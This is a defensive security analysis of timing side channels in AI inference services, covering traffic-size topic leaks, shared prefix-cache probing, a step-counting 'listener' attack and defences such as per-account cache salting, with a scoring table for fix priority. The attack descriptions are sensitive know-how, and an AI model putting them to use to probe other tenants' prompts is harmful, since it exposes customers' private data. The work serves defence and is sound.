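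Some leaks expose an AI service's customers to people who don't use the service. Most chatbots send their answers a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that an observer can often work out a conversation's topic from this traffic. The observer might be an internet provider, a government or a person on the same Wi-Fi network. The attack is not cross-tenant and doesn't involve a shared cache.

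The researchers sent 28 models many questions about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained software to recognise the topic from the encrypted traffic. The software scored above 98% for 17 of the models on a measure that combines the share of target conversations it found with the share of its alarms that were right. It scored 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% for Amazon's Nova models, possibly because these models send more words at a time.

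For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or also projected that an observer could find 5% to 20% of conversations about money laundering without any false alarms if only one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic. Microsoft's blog post about the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), warns that the amount and variety of test data limit these projections.

Even if the software raised no false alarms on any of the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could be about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, an observer who found 20% of the target conversations would get about 13 false alarms for every correct one. The experiment shows that the topic leaks, but not that a government could rely on an alarm about a particular person.

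By November 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had introduced protections. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure add random text of varying size to each piece of the answer, which hides word lengths. Microsoft tested Azure's version and no longer considers the attack a practical risk there. CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic* reports that other providers declined to act or didn't respond, although the researchers had begun notifying companies in June.

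### Whether anyone has used these leaks

None of these studies reports anyone using such a leak against a real customer. The researchers attacked accounts and servers they controlled. Checking for a known text has reached rung 2 because it worked on production services. Recovering a 16-bit secret through a gateway has also reached rung 2. PromptPeek and the attack on system prompts remain on rung 1 as demonstrations, although Song and colleagues, Gu and colleagues, Fahey, and Microsoft have published their code.

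The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, since the researchers were testing what an attacker could do, not looking for attackers. An attacker who sends a known document once looks like any other customer. Reconstructing an unknown prompt would be easier to notice, because it takes hundreds or thousands of nearly identical requests, most of them asking for very short answers. A provider or gateway could search its logs for that pattern. Logs wouldn't reveal a Whisper Leak attack, because the observer sends nothing to the service.

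## Which timing leaks an AI inference service should fix first

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft through a timing leak in an AI service, so a service can decide what to fix first by comparing what each leak offers an attacker with what closing it would require. By that measure, separating customers' caches is much better than sharing one cache and trying to disguise the timing differences.

### Scoring a fix

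A fix is more urgent if the attacker needs little, the secret is valuable, and the fix is cheap and removes most of the leak. A service can give each of these a score from 0 to 3 and multiply them:

priority = ease of attack × value of the secret × share removed × cheapness

The highest possible priority is 81. A fix that removes nothing scores zero, however cheap it is.

| Score | Ease of attack | Value of the secret | Share removed | Cheapness |
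|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Needs only an account | Keys, logins or model weights | Nearly all | Costs very little |
| 2 | Needs a view of network traffic, or rare skills | Customers' prompts or topics | A large part | Loses some speed or takes some engineering |
| 1 | Needs rare skills and a place on the victim's machine | Minor beside the service's main secret | A small part | Needs much more hardware or time |
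| 0 | – | – | Nothing | – |

Each fix's share is what it would remove once the higher-ranked fixes are in place. The scores are judgements, not measurements, but writing them down shows which ones the order depends on.

Leaks through a shared prefix cache get the top score for ease. *Governing the KV Cache* gives the example of a banking assistant that always uses the same wording to request an account's transactions. An attacker who knows the wording can send a single request to check whether someone recently asked about a particular account number. Many prompts are also worth protecting. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) used software to search three collections of chatbot conversations and found personal information in 19% to 27% of the prompts.

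Official severity ratings can suggest a different order. MITRE's *vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025) rates this leak in vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, at 2.6 out of 10. The score reflects a complex attack and a low loss of confidentiality, but not the effort needed to fix the leak. A modest leak can deserve to be fixed before a serious one if it takes much less work.

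### Giving each account its own cache

A service can separate its customers without buying more machines. When the server computes the code for the first block of a prompt, it mixes in a cache salt, a value that belongs to one account:

first code = H(salt, first block)

next code = H(previous code, next block)

H is a function that turns its inputs into a short code, and different inputs practically never produce the same code. Because the codes are chained, the salt changes all of them. If two accounts send the same document, the server looks for it under different codes, and neither account can find the other's copy. The service should derive the salt from a secret, because an attacker who could choose or guess a victim's salt could again find that victim's cached copies. *Governing the KV Cache* reports that deriving such a salt takes about 1.3 microseconds longer than computing an ordinary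 code.

The main drawback is that accounts can no longer reuse each other's cached tokens. Current prices suggest that this loss is small for busy accounts. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a million input tokens on Claude Fable 5.2 cost $8 normally, $10 when the service writes them to the cache for five minutes, and $0.20 when it reads them from the cache. The table shows what an application would pay to send the same 10,000 tokens of instructions with every request, if each request starts within five minutes of the last. The last column assumes that another account has already put the instructions in a shared cache.

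| Requests from the account | No caching | Separate cache for each account | Cache shared between accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.08 | $0.10 | $0.002 |
| 10 | $0.80 | $0.12 | $0.02 |
| 1,000 | $80.00 | $2.10 | $2.00 |

At 1,000 requests, the separate cache saves 97% of the cost, and sharing would save only another ten cents. In a similar example from OpenAI, ten requests cost 2.15 times as much as one uncached request instead of ten times. Both companies already keep different organisations' caches apart.

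Prices differ from a provider's costs, and accounts that send few requests lose much more from separate caches. In one workload that Pennas and colleagues tested, users sent prompts similar to one another's but never repeated their own, so separate caches gave no reuse. Their system, which shares selectively, achieved up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower delays than separate caches. A service with many occasional users therefore has reason to seek something less drastic than salting.

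### Why hiding a cache hit fails

Alternatively, the provider could keep sharing the cache and hide the difference in timing. Gu and colleagues suggested delaying replies to cached prompts until they take as long as replies to uncached ones. The provider would still save computing time, and an attacker would learn nothing from how quickly the service answered a request containing the text they were checking.

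In *Where the Savings Go*, published in November 2026, Sun and Xiao show that this doesn't work, because the saved time goes to the requests waiting behind the probe:

1. The server works in steps. In each step, it takes waiting requests in order of arrival until it reaches a limit, which was 2,048 tokens on the graphics chip used in most of the tests. It then starts the next step immediately.
2. The attacker sends a quick burst of "listener" requests, then the probe, then more listeners. The listeners contain random text and ask for one-token answers.
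3. If the probe's text is in the cache, the server skips that work, and every listener behind the probe moves forward by the same amount.
4. Listeners that finish in the same step get their answers together. The attacker can therefore count the steps and work out whether the server skipped anything.

On an idle server, the attacker can detect even a 16-token text by choosing the right lengths for the probe and the listener. Suppose the probe is that text plus 1,000 random tokens, and the next listener has 1,048 tokens. If the 16 tokens are in the cache, the server has 1,000 + 1,048 = 2,048 tokens left to process, which exactly fills a step. Otherwise it has 2,064, and the listener must wait for another step. In the researchers' tests, the extra step raised the listener's delay from about 153 milliseconds to more than 300.

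Sun and Xiao measure success by the one-shot advantage, which is the rate at which a single probe indicates "cached" when the text is in the cache, minus the rate when it isn't. It is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. They replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure on a single server to imitate other customers. At loads up to half the server's capacity, the advantage was at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more.

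Each probe needed between 20 and 176 requests, with more for shorter texts. A probe used at most about 22,000 input tokens, which would cost about 18 cents at $8 per million tokens. The attacker needs to send the requests quickly so that other customers' requests don't get in between, and may need several accounts to stay within the service's rate limits.

In another test, an AI application looked up passages from Wikipedia articles in response to a victim's questions. The attacker knew when the victim asked and had to identify which of four passages the application had ranked first. The attacker was right 95% of the time when the server was at a quarter of its capacity and 85% at half, compared with 25% for guessing. An attacker can therefore learn something about a private question even if the cached text is public.

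Even so, if only one in 1,000 candidate texts is in the cache, the researchers' results show only that at least 14% of positive answers are right. The true figure could be much higher.

The researchers also tested only their own servers. Commercial services may use larger steps, which make short texts harder to detect. On a chip with a default limit of 8,192 tokens, the advantage for a 1,024-token text never exceeded 0.45. When requests were assigned to four servers without regard to their caches, a single probe for such a text had an advantage of at most 0.11, because it usually reached the wrong server. However, that routing also prevents honest customers from finding cached text.

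### What random delays would cost

Adding a random delay to every answer blurs the timing signal, but an attacker can reduce the blur by averaging the times of many answers that the leak shifts by the same amount. If each answer's delay varies independently with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, the average of 16 answers has a standard deviation of only 20 ÷ √16 = 5 milliseconds.

*Governing the KV Cache* reports that random noise of 20 milliseconds almost completely stopped one published attack, but only in a simulation where a cached reply took 5 milliseconds and an uncached one 50. On real hardware, the same study measured 32.8 milliseconds with a 2,119-token opening cached and 149.6 without, a gap more than twice as large. When Sun and Xiao added the same noise to their recordings from an idle server, the attackers kept an advantage of about 0.99 for texts of 1,024 tokens or more.

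Sun and Xiao had to add average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to every answer, 9 to 16 times the shift they were trying to hide, to cut the advantage to 0.1. A 1,024-token text shifted the listeners' timings by about 69 milliseconds, so hiding it would take a delay of roughly 0.6 to 1.1 seconds. Customers would wait much longer than if the service had no cache.

### Why a visible benefit is also a signal

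Better engineering can't entirely remove the leak that occurs when one customer's request speeds up another's. Suppose Alice's answer arrives sooner because Bob sent the same text earlier. Alice can compare that time with how long the answer would otherwise have taken, and learn that somebody sent the text. To hide this, the service must make everything she sees, including later answers and bills, the same whether or not Bob sent it, which means his request can't make anything faster or cheaper for her.

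Sun and Xiao prove a version of this for any tenant who stays within the service's rate limits. If *R* is the longest that an answer can take, *k* the number of other accounts that hold the text, and *ε* the largest one-shot advantage the service allows, then

average time a tenant saves through sharing ≤ *R* × *k* × *ε*

For example, if answers take at most 2 seconds, five other accounts hold the text, and the service allows an advantage *ε* of 0.01, sharing can save a tenant at most 2 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.1 seconds on average. If *ε* is 0, sharing saves no time. The limit is much looser for text that thousands of accounts hold, so the theorem doesn't rule out sharing very common text with little leakage. The limit matters most for text that only a few accounts hold, which is the text most likely to be private.

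In principle, the provider could still save electricity by skipping the cached work, leaving the chip idle, and releasing every answer when it would have been ready without sharing. But it doesn't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to add a safety margin to every step that might contain cached text. The researchers estimate that on a busy server, these margins would use up the time saved by one 1,024-token match within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

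### Why a busy server doesn't hide the leak

Pennas and colleagues found that the leak fades as a server gets busier. They timed the first token of each answer, and at high request rates the difference between cached and uncached prompts disappeared because queueing delays masked it. Their system therefore turns protection off when the two timings look alike.

This finding is consistent with Sun and Xiao's, because the two teams measured different things. Sun and Xiao also found that load hides the probe's own timing. At a quarter and half of the server's capacity, that timing gave an advantage of only −0.03 to 0.19 for a 1,024-token text. The listeners still had an advantage of at least 0.98, because counting steps works even when each step is late. A service that monitors only the probe's timing could therefore turn off its protection while the leak remains.

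Very heavy load weakens the listener attack, mainly because the server runs out of memory and deletes the victim's text. At three-quarters of capacity, the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98. A service can't rely on this, since the attacker can wait for a quieter time. OpenAI now keeps cached text eligible for its discount for at least 30 minutes by default on newer models, and for 12 hours if the customer pays more. This may give the attacker longer to wait.

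When its protection is on, CacheSolidarity records which user first sent each block of text. If another user reuses the block, the system marks it, and from then on users can reuse only their own text after that block. This stops an attacker from trying one ending after another. It doesn't stop a correct first guess or protect secrets in a prompt's first block. Pennas and colleagues estimate that 3% to 4% of prompts remain unprotected and recommend separate caches where a service needs absolute security.

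That estimate assumes an attacker trying to reconstruct a prompt. Someone checking for a known document needs only one correct guess. Sun and Xiao detected such a document with an advantage of about 0.98 when CacheSolidarity's protection was always on. The marks leaked nearly as much, because they changed how much of a later prompt the attacker could reuse.

### Salting only part of the prompt

*Governing the KV Cache* proposes a system called KVGov, which salts the whole prompt in its basic form. The paper also suggests a compromise in which the server would leave the salt out of the codes for a template that all customers share, and add it at the block where their prompts begin to differ. Everything after that block would be private.

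For a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, caching only the shared tokens would leave the server 8 blocks to process instead of 133. *Governing the KV Cache* estimates that the first token would arrive after 41.2 milliseconds, compared with 32.8 if the whole prompt were cached and 149.6 if none of it were. This would keep 93% of the time saved by caching the whole prompt. With 1,500 shared tokens, it would keep 63%.

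Nobody has measured this compromise on a running system, and serving programs don't yet offer the setting it needs. Someone also has to decide where the private part begins. If only one law firm uses a template, a match on it reveals that the firm is active, even if the client's details stay private. The compromise therefore best suits instructions that are public or that almost every customer uses.

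### Slowing down suspected attackers

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system that counts how many different endings each user tries after the same sensitive opening. By default, it answers the first at normal speed. If a second follows soon afterwards, it delays the user's answers so that they seem as slow as uncached ones. The graphics chip does other work during the delay, so the service still saves computing time.

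In the researchers' tests, the defence cut the success rate of three published attacks to 0.4% or less. An ordinary customer's first request took about 150 milliseconds, the same as without the defence, while requests during an attack took about 418 milliseconds. On one model under heavy load, the server handled about 1.6 times as many requests with the defence as with separate caches.

Yan and Zhang don't claim that Mirage protects the first guess, and an attacker needs only one guess to confirm a known text. Mirage also frees the chip to process other requests sooner, which is what Sun and Xiao's listener attack measures. Listeners contain unrelated random text, so Mirage probably wouldn't delay them. Sun and Xiao didn't test their attack against Mirage, but it would probably work. Mirage could still help against slower attempts to reconstruct a prompt.

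### The order for three services

The table shows the priority calculations for three services, with the four scores in the same order as the formula. The public API currently uses one cache for all its accounts and keeps its keys on rented virtual machines. The gateway sends all its customers' requests through one account with each provider. The third service hosts extremely valuable model weights, sells access directly to businesses, and expects foreign intelligence services to attack it.

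| Fix | Public API | Gateway | Host of valuable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account-level isolation | 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 | 3 × 2 × 0 × 3 = 0 | 3 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 27 |
| Passing end-user boundaries through gateways | 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 | 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 | 3 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 9 |
| Padding streamed traffic | 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 | 2 × 1 × 2 × 3 = 12 |
| Constant-time cryptography | 1 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 | 1 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 | 2 × 3 × 1 × 3 = 18 |
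| Memory unmapping on hosts | 1 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 | 1 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 | 2 × 3 × 0 × 2 = 0 |
| Dedicated hardware | 1 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 |
| Removing revealing metadata | 3 × 2 × 0 × 2 = 0 | 3 × 2 × 0 × 2 = 0 | 3 × 1 × 0 × 2 = 0 |
| Random delays | 3 × 2 × 0 × 1 = 0 | 3 × 2 × 0 × 1 = 0 | 3 × 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 |

A public API should first salt its cache by account, because anyone with an account can exploit a shared cache, and busy customers lose little when they stop sharing one. But a customer may serve thousands of people through one account, and the provider can't tell them apart, so it should also accept a separate key for each end user and include it in the salt. This puts little burden on the provider, because each customer decides how much reuse to give up. OpenAI already accepts such a key and says that it helps prevent people from probing for one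 another's cached text. Its guide describes the key mainly as a way to keep separate records of cache use, and doesn't promise that it eliminates timing leaks.

Padding streamed answers comes third. It protects against people who can watch a customer's network traffic, and OpenAI and Microsoft have shown that it is practical. Using up-to-date, constant-time encryption software also takes little effort, but the attacks it prevents are much harder to carry out. A service that runs on rented machines can't make customers' memory inaccessible to the hypervisor, but it can choose a cloud provider that does.

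**Gateway.** Account-level isolation scores zero because the gateway's customers all share an account. The gateway has to tell the provider which customer sent each request, or let customers use their own provider keys, which stopped the leaks in Fahey's tests. Either way, the gateway loses some reuse between its customers, so this fix scores lower for cheapness than it does for the API. Sun and colleagues point out that isolation depends on the exact route a request takes. A gateway therefore needs to test every combination of model and provider.

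For a service that hosts valuable weights, the most important secret is the weights or the key that protects them, and a prefix cache reveals neither. The attackers also have skills that most criminals lack, so attacks on the hardware score 2 for ease instead of 1. Dedicated servers come first because they keep other tenants off the machine. They also add less expense for this service than for others, since a large model tends to fill whole servers anyway. Once no other tenants run code there, unmapping memory adds almost no extra protection. Account-level isolation still comes second because it is so cheap.

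Removing metadata and adding random delays score zero everywhere because better fixes have already closed the same leak. When customers have separate caches, the cached-token count reflects only their own requests, and they need it to check their bills.

### What would change the order

For the public API, account-level isolation would still rank first or joint first if any one of its scores were a point lower. If most of the service's reuse were between accounts, isolation's cheapness score would be 1 and its priority would fall to 18, below padding. A service that keeps sharing for this reason should tell customers what they might reveal and let them opt out.

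For gateways that can't pass a customer's identity to the provider, removing the cached-token count would score 3 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 12. The gateway would also have to stop passing on the discount for each request, since cached tokens on Claude Fable 5.2 cost a fortieth of the normal price and the bill would reveal a match. Response times would still reveal it, so turning caching off for that route would be safer.

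Padding becomes more urgent if governments monitor the service's customers. If a conversation's topic could put someone in prison, the topic's value score rises from 2 to 3. A government that controls the network can also watch the traffic easily, which raises the ease score to 3. The priority becomes 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54, the same as for account-level isolation on the public API.

If a ready-made tool for reading other tenants' memory appeared, attackers would no longer need rare skills. For the public API and the gateway, this would raise the ease score from 1 to 2 and double the priority of memory unmapping to 24. The change would matter less to the host of valuable weights, unless it couldn't get dedicated servers. In that case, memory unmapping would also score 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 there, just behind account-level isolation.
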